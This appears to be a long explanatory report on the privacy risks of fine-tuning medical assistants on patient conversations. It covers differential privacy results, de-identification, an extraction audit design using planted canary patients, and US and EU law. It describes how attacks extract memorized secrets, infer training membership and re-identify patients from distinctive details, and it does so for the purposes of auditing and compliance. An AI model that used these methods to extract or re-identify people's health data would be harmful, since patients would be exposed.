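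Differential privacy looks more effective in tests with planted secrets. In an earlier experiment described by Sarkar and colleagues, Yue and colleagues put five invented secrets into Yelp reviews and trained GPT-2 to write new reviews. Without differential privacy, the model reproduced four of the five. At ε = 4 it reproduced none, even with 100 repetitions. By the arithmetic for repeated records, a secret that appears 100 times has a guarantee of only ε = 400, so a weak guarantee does not mean the secret will leak.

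Differential privacy had little effect on the quality of Llama-3.1's notes. At ε = 1, they contained 22% of the requested phrases word for word, compared with 19% without privacy. For GPT-2, the share fell from 24% without privacy to 5% with it. The evaluation measured how similar the generated notes were to real ones, but it did not include clinicians' judgments or test the notes as training data for another model.

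### Adding noise to the words

Noise can also be added to the text itself. In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced each word in 102 intensive-care notes with a randomly chosen one, favoring words with similar meanings. Unlike DP-SGD, this also protects patients from people who read the dataset. The researchers tested the method alone, after a tagger had removed identifiers, and after a language model had removed them.

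Only the combination of a language model and noise kept leakage below 10% of identifiers. Used alone, GPT-4o, which leaked the least of the five language models, missed 310 of 879 identifiers and wrongly marked thousands of other items.

The noise also ruined much of the medical content. Programs trained on each version of the notes to classify drugs and disorders had F1 scores of 0.91 with the original notes, 0.97 after redaction by a language model, and at most 0.45 after redaction and noise. At the strictest settings, too few linked drugs and disorders remained to train a second program to detect side effects.

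These results used ε values between 8 and 1,024, and Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical protection weakens when ε is above 10. The method adds noise to each word separately, so the guarantee for a whole note is even weaker. In an alignment dataset, random replacement could change "lupus" in Dan's reply to another disease and teach the assistant incorrect medical information. Removing identifiers and inserting consistent surrogates does far less damage to the medical content.

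### Using less patient data

DP-SGD limits what a model memorizes. Developers can combine it with several simpler measures that reduce memorization, keep identifying content out of the training data, or make extraction harder.

Deduplication, or removing repeated text, helps most with copied material such as chart summaries. It does little for details that occur once, which models can also memorize.

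Careless deduplication could even increase memorization. Suppose a developer deletes the line about the brother's lupus from Ruth's chart summary but leaves it in Dan's reply. The model can no longer copy the illness from the prompt, and the experiments with hidden codes suggest that this makes the model more likely to memorize it. Dropping whole conversations is safer than deleting repeated lines from prompts, and with differential privacy it also strengthens the guarantee for each patient.

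Invented dialogues contain no patient's words to de-identify. Clinicians can write both sides of a conversation, or a model can simulate them. How well this protects patients depends on where the details come from. A simulator that draws on health records may reproduce parts of them, and a clinician asked to invent a patient may well think of one they have treated. In the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, nurses wrote ideal replies to real messages, which replaced only the clinician's half of the conversation and left the patients' words in place.

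A developer could also keep the clinicians' judgement and discard the conversations. Ratings alone are not enough, because a reward model needs replies to score, so a rubric is more useful. A reviewer could read Dan's reply and write the rule "ask about morning stiffness when a patient reports swollen hands", which a model could then use to grade replies to invented messages. This keeps identifying content out of training as long as the rules stay general. A rule about farriers whose brothers have lupus would put Ruth's identifying details back into training. Rubrics also lose much of what makes real dialogue valuable, such as how Dan reassures a worried patient.

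Restricted access makes it harder to extract what a model has memorized. A hospital can keep the model on its own network, limit the number of queries and hide the probabilities that many attacks rely on. But the model still contains the information, so one theft or public release ends the protection. The staff who still have access may also be the most dangerous users, because they can look up the appointment details that made the attacks by Ronaghi and colleagues most successful.

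Publishing only aggregate summaries of chats is not a safe substitute. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from such summaries in tests on synthetic conversations.

None of these measures stops someone from linking an output to a patient once the model has produced it. To prevent that, the developer has to remove or generalise distinctive details, such as the ferry fire, before training.

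### An audit a developer could run

An audit has to begin before training, because the developer needs to leave some patients out of the training data. For each patient in the test group, the developer sets aside another patient of similar age, sex, illness and number of conversations, as Ronaghi and colleagues did with clinical notes.

The developer also needs canaries, which are invented patients planted in the training data, because nobody can be sure which facts about real patients a model could have guessed. In one design, the developer invents 600 patients, each with a rare combination of job, event and family illness, and adds a random 300 to the training data. Their conversations should resemble real ones, with some facts in the patient's messages, some only in the clinician's replies, and some repeated over several visits. If the auditors can't extract any of the 300, they can be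 95% confident that the true extraction rate for similar canaries is below 1%, assuming independent results. The auditors also run the attacks on the 300 unused patients to measure how often the attacks succeed by luck.

The same canaries can expose a false claim of differential privacy. If an attack flags a share T of the canaries used in training and a share F of the unused ones, the definition implies that

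ε ≥ log((T − δ) / F)

With T = 60%, F = 5% and a negligible δ, ε must be at least 2.5, before allowing for sampling error. A developer who had promised ε = 1 per patient would have to check the code and the choice of record for a mistake.

The auditors should then repeat the tests with different levels of knowledge. The table uses Ruth as an example.

| Attacker | What the auditors put in the prompt | What they look for |
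|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Age, district and trade | Any illness |
| Neighbour | The same, plus the ferry fire | Symptoms or family history |
| Relative | Name, birth date and appointment details | A diagnosis she has not shared |
| Researcher with the dataset | Her de-identified conversation | The missing name or dates |
| Labeller | Her message and both replies | Signs that the pair was in training |

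Annamalai and colleagues argue that audits are most informative when they assume a stronger attacker than the most practical one. For a hospital's model, that attacker could be an employee who can see the model's probabilities and knows how the training data was formatted.

For preference pairs, the PrivDPO paper supplies a simple measure. An attack guesses which reply people preferred, and the auditors compute

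advantage = gain on training pairs − gain on held-out pairs

where each gain is the improvement in the attack's accuracy between the original model and the trained one. Subtracting the second gain removes what the model has learned about good replies in general. The advantage was 7 to 10 percentage points for ordinary DPO and less than 1 point for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5. This measures only leakage of the judgements, so the auditors would still need to search for the patients' facts.

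The developer should run all the tests after each training stage and report the results separately for patients with rare illnesses or many conversations. The auditors should also attack a copy of the model that the developer has deliberately trained for too many epochs, as Bhujel did. If the attacks fail on that copy, their failure on the real model is very weak evidence that it doesn't leak patient data.

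## What United States law allows and forbids

Suppose Ruth Calloway's clinic records her next visit with an ambient scribe, the scribe's vendor removes the identifiers, and a developer buys the transcript to train a medical assistant. No single American law governs all these steps. Wiretapping laws apply to the recording. HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to what the clinic and the vendor do with it, but mostly stops applying once they have de-identified the transcript. Ruth's remaining protection comes from state law, consumer-protection law and contracts.

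### Consent to the recording

The federal Wiretap Act generally lets someone record a conversation if one participant agrees, so Dan Osei's consent would normally be enough. The main exception is a recording made to commit a crime or civil wrong. Some states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree, so if Ruth brought her brother, the clinic would need his consent too.

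Most of the recent lawsuits concern Abridge, a company that makes an ambient scribe. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital system, in state court in late November 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). He learned that a July appointment had been recorded when he read his notes from it. He alleges that the software falsely wrote in patients' charts that they had agreed to be recorded, and says that the clinic apologised and told him Abridge might keep the file for about a month (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Sharp declined to comment. In December 2025 the case was still a proposed class action, meaning that no judge had yet allowed Saucedo to sue on behalf of other patients.

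Damages could be large. The law firm Potter Handy filed its *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) in April against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. The complaint lists $5,000 per violation under the state's recording law, or three times the actual loss if that is more. It also lists $1,000 for the negligent release of medical information and up to $10,000 under the Wiretap Act. Saucedo estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 each, 100,000 claims would come to $500 million.

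It is less clear whether anyone trained a model on these recordings. The Sutter complaint alleges only that Abridge's handling of them "may involve" access for purposes that include "model improvement".

A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio makes the allegation about training more directly. WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) describes a federal complaint, reported on November 27, in which a mother says the hospital recorded her children's visits without meaningful consent. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) adds that Abridge allegedly used the conversations to improve its products, and that the children's care included mental health services. The mother wants damages and an order to stop the hospital from using the software. The hospital strongly disputes the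 allegations and says it complies with HIPAA.

Van Alstin also writes that the case has received class-action status, but this is probably a mistake. WHIO reports only that someone filed a class action, and a federal judge has to certify the class before the case can proceed on behalf of everyone in it. Certification usually takes many months.

The hospital could lose even if it is right about HIPAA. HIPAA does not require a clinic to get consent before recording a visit for treatment, so complying with it does not settle a claim under another law. However, Ohio generally requires only one participant's consent to a recording, which may make the mother's case harder than Saucedo's.

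Other suits are testing the same laws. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports one in Pennsylvania involving Abridge and Allegheny Health Network. Outside medicine, plaintiffs have accused Otter.ai of training its transcription tool on users' conversations (Ruehr, *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*). Wiretapping claims can also concern written data. According to Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking*, a federal judge in Illinois let patients pursue federal and state claims that a health technology company had passed portal users' health information to Google.

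Patients may find it hard to check what an AI scribe recorded. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports a 2026 ruling by a Washington judge who compared exam-room audio to a clinician's handwritten notes. Under that reasoning, a patient could ask for the finished note but not for the recording, which a vendor might turn into training data.

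### What the vendor may do with it

HIPAA applies to health insurers, billing clearinghouses and most health care providers, which are known as covered entities. It also applies to their business associates, the companies that handle patients' information for them. Ruth's clinic is a covered entity and the scribe vendor is its business associate. Protected health information is, broadly, identifiable health information that a covered entity or business associate holds.

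The vendor may use Ruth's recording only as its contract with the clinic allows. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, explains in *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate* that removing identifiers is itself a use of protected information. A vendor may therefore de-identify recordings for its own purposes only if its contract permits de-identification, either explicitly or as part of a broader use.

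HHS took a similar position when writing the Privacy Rule. It told a commenter worried about data mining that the contract must explicitly identify the uses it permits, as quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014). A hospital reviewing a scribe contract should therefore look for clauses on de-identification and product improvement, even if the contract never mentions AI training.

The law is less clear on whether a vendor can train on recordings that still identify patients. The clinic can use protected information for its own operations, which include improving the quality of care, and can hire a vendor to help. The contract may also let the vendor use the information for its own "proper management and administration". A vendor can argue that this includes improving its software, but training a model to sell to other hospitals seems a poor fit. The vendor can avoid the question by de-identifying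 the recordings first, if the contract allows de-identification.

The vendor must also limit the information it takes. The Privacy Rule (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*) forbids using or requesting a whole medical record unless the purpose specifically justifies it. If a dataset attaches chart information to each conversation, someone has to justify how much of the chart to include before removing the identifiers.

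### What changes after de-identification

Once the vendor has properly de-identified Ruth's transcript, HIPAA no longer treats it as protected information. The clinic or the vendor can then use or sell it without asking her, for any purpose that other laws allow. Selling it before de-identification would generally require her written authorisation under HIPAA.

The developer that buys the transcript has no HIPAA duties towards Ruth. For example, HHS explains in *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified* that a cloud company that stores only de-identified data is not a business associate, and that HIPAA's Security Rule doesn't require it to protect the data.

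HIPAA does not require buyers of de-identified records to promise not to re-identify patients, though a hospital may demand that promise, according to HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). The rules are stricter for a limited data set, which can keep towns, ZIP codes and exact dates. A hospital may share one only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients.

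Safe Harbor also requires removing unique identifying characteristics, but the rules for a limited data set do not. Ruth's trade could therefore stay in a limited data set, though the recipient would have promised not to use it to find her. If software misses the trade in a transcript prepared under Safe Harbor, HIPAA does not stop the buyer from using it to find her.

### When a hospital knows that a patient is identifiable

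HHS's guidance supports removing Ruth's trade. It gives an occupation, "current President of State University", as its example of a unique identifying characteristic. "The only farrier on the island" seems just as distinctive, although HHS has not ruled on anything like it.

Safe Harbor also fails if the hospital has actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. The department takes this to mean "clear and direct" knowledge, according to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*. The clinic would probably have such knowledge if Dan read the transcript and told the vendor that everyone on the island would recognise Ruth.

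According to HHS, a hospital can know about published re-identification methods without having actual knowledge that someone will use them on its data, so a hospital that has read the NYU study can still use Safe Harbor. The department reasoned that Safe Harbor was supposed to be simple, and that hospitals should not have to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. This reasoning was more convincing in 2012, when re-identification took expertise, than it is now that a language model can search the web for a few dollars.

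The actual-knowledge standard discourages hospitals from testing whether patients can be identified from their transcripts. If a clinic runs a web-searching model on its transcripts and the model identifies Ruth, the clinic has actual knowledge about her record and must act on it. A clinic that never runs the test can truthfully say it did not know. Expert Determination is better in this respect because the expert must consider what a recipient could find out.

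Read literally, Safe Harbor excludes any conversation that keeps even one listed identifier, so it is poorly suited to software that misses some. Under Expert Determination, an expert can take a known error rate into account and still find that the risk of re-identification is very small. That probably makes Expert Determination easier to defend for a large collection of dialogue.

### When a model reveals a patient's details

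HIPAA defines disclosure broadly, to include "divulging in any manner" information outside the organisation that holds it. The definition does not mention AI models, and no known court decision or HHS ruling settles how it applies to them. That probably depends on what a model was trained on and who runs it.

| Situation | Likely position under HIPAA |
|---|---|
| A clinic trains a model on identified messages, and an outsider gets Ruth's diagnosis from it | Probably a disclosure by the clinic |
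| A developer outside HIPAA trains on properly de-identified messages, and the model mentions the island's farrier | Not covered |
| A stranger uses that output to find Ruth | Not covered |
| Software missed Ruth's surname, and the developer's model outputs it | The clinic or vendor may have broken the rule when it sent the transcript |

HHS gave some indication of its view on the first situation in January 2025, when it proposed changes to the Security Rule. It wrote that HIPAA protects electronic health information in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a covered entity or business associate maintains. This implies that a model itself can contain protected information. However, the statement is in the commentary on a proposal, and HHS gave no test for deciding which models do.

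A test would be difficult to write. The models that Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned revealed only a small share of birth dates. It isn't clear whether a hospital that released such a model would have disclosed every birth date in the data, only those that someone extracted, or none. Ruth might also need a comparison with patients whose records weren't used in training to show that the model had not just guessed her diagnosis, but she would have no access to the training data.

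In the last situation, the most important event was the clinic's release of the transcript, before training. If the transcript did not meet the standard, the clinic may have disclosed protected information without permission. HIPAA presumes that such a disclosure is a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The clinic must tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the developer was never a business associate, the rules do not require it to retrain or delete the model.

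Ruth could complain to HHS, but HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. Patients who go to court have to rely on other laws, and this has been difficult when the data had no names.

### Dinerstein v. Google

Matt Dinerstein, a former patient of the University of Chicago's hospital, sued the university and Google in 2019. The university had given Google several years of patient records for research on predicting medical events. The records had no names, but they kept the dates of service and included free-text notes that Google described as de-identified. Dinerstein argued that Google could identify patients by combining the dates with location data from their phones. Google's contract with the university prohibited it from trying to identify patients.

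A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020 because Dinerstein had not shown that he lost money. She did accept that the university might have broken a promise to its patients, partly because it had received a licence to use the models that Google trained. That licence could count as payment, which would make the transfer a sale of protected information.

In July 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held that Dinerstein lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, because he did not allege that Google had identified him or tried to, and the possibility that Google might do so in future was too speculative. The court did not decide whether the university had followed HIPAA.

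A patient today could cite the newer re-identification studies to argue that the risk is less speculative, but this might not be enough, because the studies do not show that anyone has searched for that particular patient. Ruth would have a stronger case if she could get a model to produce her own details. Saucedo and the other patients suing over recordings don't have to show that anyone could identify them from a dataset, because their complaint is about the recording itself.

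### Consumer chatbots and state privacy laws

If Ruth typed her message into a general-purpose chatbot, HIPAA would usually not apply, because the chatbot's developer would not be working for her clinic or insurer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises or treats users unfairly. In 2023, it required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private.

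The FTC can also make a company delete a model. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data the company had collected from children without parental consent. A developer that trains an assistant on chats it had promised not to use could face a similar order, and would lose far more by deleting the model than by deleting the chats alone.

A separate FTC rule requires some health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about breaches. The FTC amended it in 2024 to make clear that a breach includes sharing data without the user's permission. The rule covers electronic health records that people manage for themselves and that can draw information from more than one source. A chatbot connected to a user's medical records and fitness tracker is more likely to be covered than one that receives only typed questions.

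Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before collecting health data beyond what it needs to provide a service the consumer has requested, and it lets consumers sue. Training a future model on someone's questions would often go beyond that need. The act exempts de-identified data if the company publicly commits not to re-identify it and requires recipients by contract to do the same. New York's legislature passed a broad health privacy bill in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December.

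California has the most detailed rules for de-identified patient data that started out under HIPAA. Since 2021, state law has banned re-identifying such data or trying to, with exceptions that include treatment, public health and some research. If either party to a sale or licence lives or does business in California, the contract must:

- state that the data includes de-identified patient information
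- state that the law prohibits the buyer from re-identifying it
- stop the buyer from passing the data on to anyone who is not bound by the same or stricter terms

These rules fill part of the gap that HIPAA leaves after de-identification. If California law applied, for instance, a developer could not legally search the web for Ruth. The law does let a company that holds the data hire someone to test the de-identification by attacking it, but the contract must forbid any other use of the results and require the tester to return or destroy the data afterwards. A researcher who attacks a licensed dataset without such a contract might break the law, even if the aim is to protect patients.

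California's ban on re-identification offers less protection against someone who gets details from a model. It covers information that met the de-identification standard, and a court could decide either way on whether a model's output qualifies. The ban would also be hard to enforce because a person who looks up an island farrier leaves little evidence of why.

### Therapy and addiction treatment

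HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes. These are notes in which a mental health professional records or analyses what a patient said in a private session, kept separate from the main record. Most uses require the patient's written authorisation. Since HHS treats de-identification as a use, a clinic probably needs authorisation even to strip the names from these notes. HIPAA's exception for training programmes is for students and practitioners learning to treat patients, so it would not cover a language model.

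This protection may not extend to therapy transcripts. A recording that goes into the ordinary medical record does not meet the definition, because it is not kept separate. It is also unclear whether an automatic transcript counts as a professional's notes. The most intimate conversations in an alignment dataset could therefore have less protection than a therapist's private summary of them. Illinois closed part of this gap in August 2025 with a law requiring therapists to get written consent before using AI in sessions they record or transcribe.

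Federal rules known as Part 2 protect records from federally assisted programmes that treat addiction. These programmes had until February 2026 to comply with amendments that align the rules' de-identification standard with HIPAA's. A vendor can therefore de-identify these records in the same way as records covered by HIPAA, although the rules for sharing identified records still differ.

Whether Part 2 applies depends mainly on where the information comes from. If Ruth told Dan during an ordinary visit that she had once been treated for alcohol addiction, his record of her words would normally have only HIPAA's general protection. A dataset from general practices may therefore contain addiction histories even if it has no records from treatment programmes.

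### Research and access to MIMIC

Universities must also follow the Common Rule when they do federally funded research on people. The rule normally requires an ethics board to review the research, but it does not cover work on existing records if the researchers cannot readily work out whose records they are. A company that uses its own money is generally not subject to the rule, so a company and a university could train the same model on the same conversations under very different oversight.

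The word "readily" may matter more as identification gets easier. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, which lets them respond to models that can search the web. HIPAA has no such schedule for its list of eighteen identifiers, which has not changed since HHS adopted it in the early 2000s.

Dataset owners can set stricter terms by contract. PhysioNet, the platform that distributes the MIMIC intensive-care records, gives access only to people who have completed research ethics training and signed an agreement. They agree not to share the data or try to identify anyone in it, and to report any identifying details they find. In 2023 PhysioNet warned that sending the records to an online service such as ChatGPT could violate the ban on sharing.

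PhysioNet also tells researchers to treat models trained on the records as sensitive and to share them under the same terms as the original data. Me-LLaMA, which reproduced passages from MIMIC notes in tests by Li and colleagues, is available on PhysioNet under such terms. This policy is a cautious answer to the question HIPAA leaves open, because it treats a model as something that may contain its training data until someone shows otherwise. The National Institutes of Health took a similar approach to human genetic data in March 2025, when it restricted the sharing of generative models trained on its controlled collections.

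These agreements bind only the people who sign them. If someone leaked Me-LLaMA, PhysioNet could withdraw that person's access, but it would have no contract with whoever downloaded the leaked copy.

### Transfers to other countries

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data transfers, which took effect in April 2025, is unusual because it covers de-identified data. It is a national security measure that limits access to Americans' sensitive data by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and by companies and people with certain ties to them. It applies to health data on more than 10,000 people, even if the data are encrypted.

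Many alignment datasets would exceed this limit. The portal messages that Liu and colleagues used far exceed it, and those that Seegmiller and colleagues used exceed it by about a hundred patients. A hospital could not sell either collection to a Chinese AI company, even if an expert had certified the de-identification. It could hire a labelling contractor in China only under federal security requirements that restrict access to the data. When a company sells such data to a buyer in any other foreign country, the contract must forbid resale to the six countries. The rule exempts some transactions, including federally funded research.

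The rule also covers models that can leak their training data. In one of its examples, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health data, and the chatbot can reproduce that data when prompted. If the company knows or should know this, and knowingly licenses the chatbot to a customer covered by the restrictions, the licence counts as a prohibited data sale. A developer that sells a medical assistant worldwide may therefore need to test whether training data can be extracted from it to comply with national security law, even though HIPAA does not require such tests.

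## What European, British and Australian law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies established in the European Union wherever the people in their data live, so it could apply to a developer in Dublin who bought Ruth Calloway's de-identified transcript from her American clinic. Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove. The transcript is personal data if someone could identify Ruth from it by "means reasonably likely to be used"; otherwise it is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

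Whether a method is reasonably likely to be used to identify someone depends on its cost, the time it takes and the technology available. Courts can disregard a method if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort.

### Why data that meets HIPAA may still be personal

A transcript can meet Safe Harbor but fail the European test because of the details left in it. A web-searching model could probably trace Ruth from her trade and the ferry fire for a few dollars. Having no actual knowledge of this would not help the clinic under the GDPR, because the test concerns what people could do. The result can also change without any change to the file, since a search that took an investigator several days in 2019 may now take a model a few minutes.

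HIPAA's Expert Determination comes closer to the European test, but it covers only the risk that expected recipients could identify someone. The GDPR test also covers other people who might obtain the data.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the test to ordinary prose in *OC v Commission* (2024), a case about an EU body's press release that described a person without naming her. The court examined whether readers could identify her by combining the release's statements with information on the internet. A judge could ask the same question about Ruth's message.

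### When the hospital keeps the key

Hospitals often replace names with codes and keep a table that links each code to a patient. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation if the hospital stores the table separately and protects it. Until recently, it was unclear whether coded data counted as personal data for everyone who held it or only for those who could access the table.

*European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each had a random code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte.

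The court held that coded data is not personal in all cases and for every person. It was interpreting the privacy law for EU institutions, but it reads the matching terms in the GDPR in the same way. For a hospital that keeps the key, Ruth's transcript is still personal data. For a developer without the key, it is not personal if two conditions hold:

1. The developer cannot undo the coding.
2. The coding really does prevent the developer from identifying Ruth, including by cross-checking her words against other information.

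A developer can usually meet the first condition if the hospital keeps the key secure. Ruth's message fails the second because the clues to her identity are in the text. A message from a patient with a cold and an office job might meet it. If a developer can't tell which conversations are like Ruth's, the safest course is to treat the whole dataset as personal data.

A contract that forbids re-identification may help the developer, but how much is unclear. The court treats a risk as insignificant when the law prohibits identification, and a contractual promise is weaker than a legal ban. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered a similar problem in a letter about sharing Google's search data with rivals. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EDPB accepted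 anonymisation backed by contracts, even though it called the data highly unique, and that a lawyer thinks this contradicts the EDPB's own guidance.

If the developer sends Ruth's transcript to a contractor who has the means to identify her, the Court of Justice would regard it as personal data for that transfer and for whatever the contractor does with it, even if it was not personal data while only the developer held it.

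The court also held that the SRB had to name possible recipients when it collected the comments, whether or not the comments would be personal data for Deloitte. By the same reasoning, a European hospital that plans to share conversations with a developer should tell patients so when it records the conversations. The court did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone, and it sent the case back to a lower court on another point.

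Dan Osei also has rights in the transcript. The court held that opinions are closely linked to the person who expresses them, so his clinical judgement about Ruth's hands is probably information about both of them.

The EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and took comments until October 30. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, writes that the draft follows the same approach, so data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. She adds that keeping a genetic dataset away from a patient's relatives does not stop someone from using the relatives' genetic information to identify the patient. Conversations have a milder form of this problem, since a public post by Ruth's brother about his lupus could help a stranger identify her.

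### When a trained model is anonymous

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), requested by the Irish regulator, considers whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. It concludes that such models are not always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though nobody can read it there directly.

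A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain personal data about the people in its training data, either by extracting it from the model itself or by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to obtain it. A model designed to answer questions about particular patients in its training data therefore cannot be anonymous.

The opinion requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model that exposes a few patients is not anonymous, even if its average risk is low. Like HIPAA, the opinion sets no numerical threshold. Even if an audit with 300 invented patients found none of them exposed, the extraction rate could still be nearly 1%, or about 100 people in a dataset of 10,000.

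Regulators may also accept less testing for a model that only a hospital's employees can use than for one that anybody can download, because the potential attackers differ. They should still consider direct access to the parameters and unintended disclosure, so an output filter addresses only part of the risk.

### What evidence a developer needs

The EDPB expects a developer to be able to document:

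- how it chose its sources and kept personal data out of them
- whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and why it rejected them if it did
- training methods that reduce memorization, especially differential privacy
- reviews of the code and of the chosen protections
- who attacked the model, when, how and with what results

The attacks could include membership inference, attempts to infer patients' attributes, and searches for copied or reconstructed training data. If a regulator cannot confirm from the records that the protections work, it can find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has shown a leak. A European developer could not rely on an evaluation like the one by Liu and colleagues, which did not test for leakage.

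The attack by Ronaghi and colleagues revealed diagnoses from appointment details that a relative could easily have, which is much stronger evidence against anonymity than the text Me-LLaMA copied from de-identified notes. The copied text is fairly weak evidence because some of it may not describe a real person and an attacker needs the start of the note to extract it.

Membership inference can also defeat a claim of anonymity when being in the dataset is itself revealing, as it was for the therapy transcripts. An AUC close to 0.5 is only weak reassurance because it is an average, so an attack can fail on most patients and still reliably detect a few.

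The EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data that a model infers statistically, so a model that falsely attributes HIV to a patient in its training data could fail the test even if it memorized nothing about HIV from her records.

The opinion notes that withstanding an attack is evidence only of resistance to that attack. Differential privacy with one record per patient and a small ε would be better evidence.

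The opinion covers only models trained on personal data. A developer might argue that the opinion does not apply because its coded transcripts were anonymous in its hands. This argument would be risky for a public model. If the model repeats that the writer is the island's only farrier, its users can search for her. The court's reasoning about passing data to people who can identify someone would then seem to apply to the model's output too.

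### Legal bases for using health data

Under the GDPR, a developer that holds personal health data needs a legal basis under Article 6, which covers all personal data, and an exception to Article 9's prohibition on using health data. As under HIPAA, removing identifiers is itself a use of the data, so the hospital needs both before it starts removing them.

Explicit consent satisfies both articles if the patient gives it freely and knows what the data will be used for. Getting consent is practical in a study of 100 patients but much harder when the data are old portal messages from 98,808 patients. Ruth also can't consent for her brother, and the fact that he has lupus is health data about him.

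Another exception covers scientific research, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for patients, so whether it applies varies by country. A university studying medical dialogue has a stronger claim to it than a company tuning a commercial assistant. A hospital can more plausibly rely on the exception for providing and managing health care if it is improving a tool for its own staff than if it is selling the transcripts.

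Companies often rely on legitimate interest under Article 6. The EDPB sets out three steps: the interest must be lawful, clear and real; using the data must be necessary; and the patients' interests must not outweigh the developer's. The second step is hard to meet if a less intrusive method would work. Liévin and colleagues improved a diagnostic agent with simulated patients, so a regulator could ask why another developer needs conversations with real ones. The developer could answer that simulations miss how clinicians talk, but it would need evidence that the real conversations help.

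The third step depends partly on what patients expect. The EDPB cites a ruling in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's large-scale use of personal data in ways users did not expect. Patients who write to a nurse about swollen hands have even less reason to expect that their messages will train a commercial product.

Legitimate interest does not lift the ban in Article 9. The EDPB opinion mostly leaves that article aside, but it cites a strict rule from the same Meta case. If a dataset mixes sensitive and ordinary data that the collector cannot separate, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the ban unless an exception applies. Nearly every clinical conversation contains at least one sensitive item.

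These rules also cover medical questions posted on public forums. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted in July 2026, apply the same three steps to scraped data and advise developers to consider synthetic data before scraping.

### Erasure from a trained model

Patients can ask an organisation to erase their data in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent or the organisation has used the data unlawfully. Exceptions include research that erasure would seriously impair. The developer can easily delete Ruth's transcript from the dataset if it can find it. The hospital can look up her code and give it to the developer, but if the hospital has destroyed the key, her request may be impossible to carry out.

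Erasing Ruth's data from the model is harder. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it and there is nothing to erase. If it is not, the developer could retrain it without Ruth's conversation, try to make it unlearn the conversation, or block outputs about her. Blocking leaves the information in the parameters. Retraining is the most reliable option, and it takes less computation if the model was fine-tuned on conversations rather than trained from scratch, because the developer can return to the version from before fine-tuning. If the developer used differential privacy with a small ε for each patient, it could argue that retraining without Ruth's conversation would produce almost the same model.

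According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), regulators can fine a developer that has broken the law or order it to erase part of the dataset. If erasing only part is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. They should consider whether retraining the model would be enough. The EDPB also expects a hospital that buys a model to check that the developer did not train it unlawfully.

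The EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous. The developer could still face penalties for the training.

It is easier to let patients object before training starts. The European Data Protection Board suggests leaving time between collecting a dataset and using it, and offering an unconditional opt-out. A hospital could hold each transcript for a few months before releasing it.

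### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will give researchers and companies a common process for accessing health records in the EU. Most of its rules on reusing records apply from March 26, 2029, and those on genetic data and some other categories from March 26, 2031. The 2029 date would probably apply to portal messages and transcripts stored in a patient's electronic record.

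A developer will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. Training and testing algorithms for health care is a permitted purpose, while advertising and decisions that harm individuals, such as raising their insurance premiums, are prohibited. The access body will supply anonymous data if that is enough for the purpose. Otherwise it can supply pseudonymised data without the key.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds. An opt-out does not affect permits that the access body has already issued, so a patient who opts out late may remain in a training set. Countries can also make limited exceptions to the opt-out for some public purposes.

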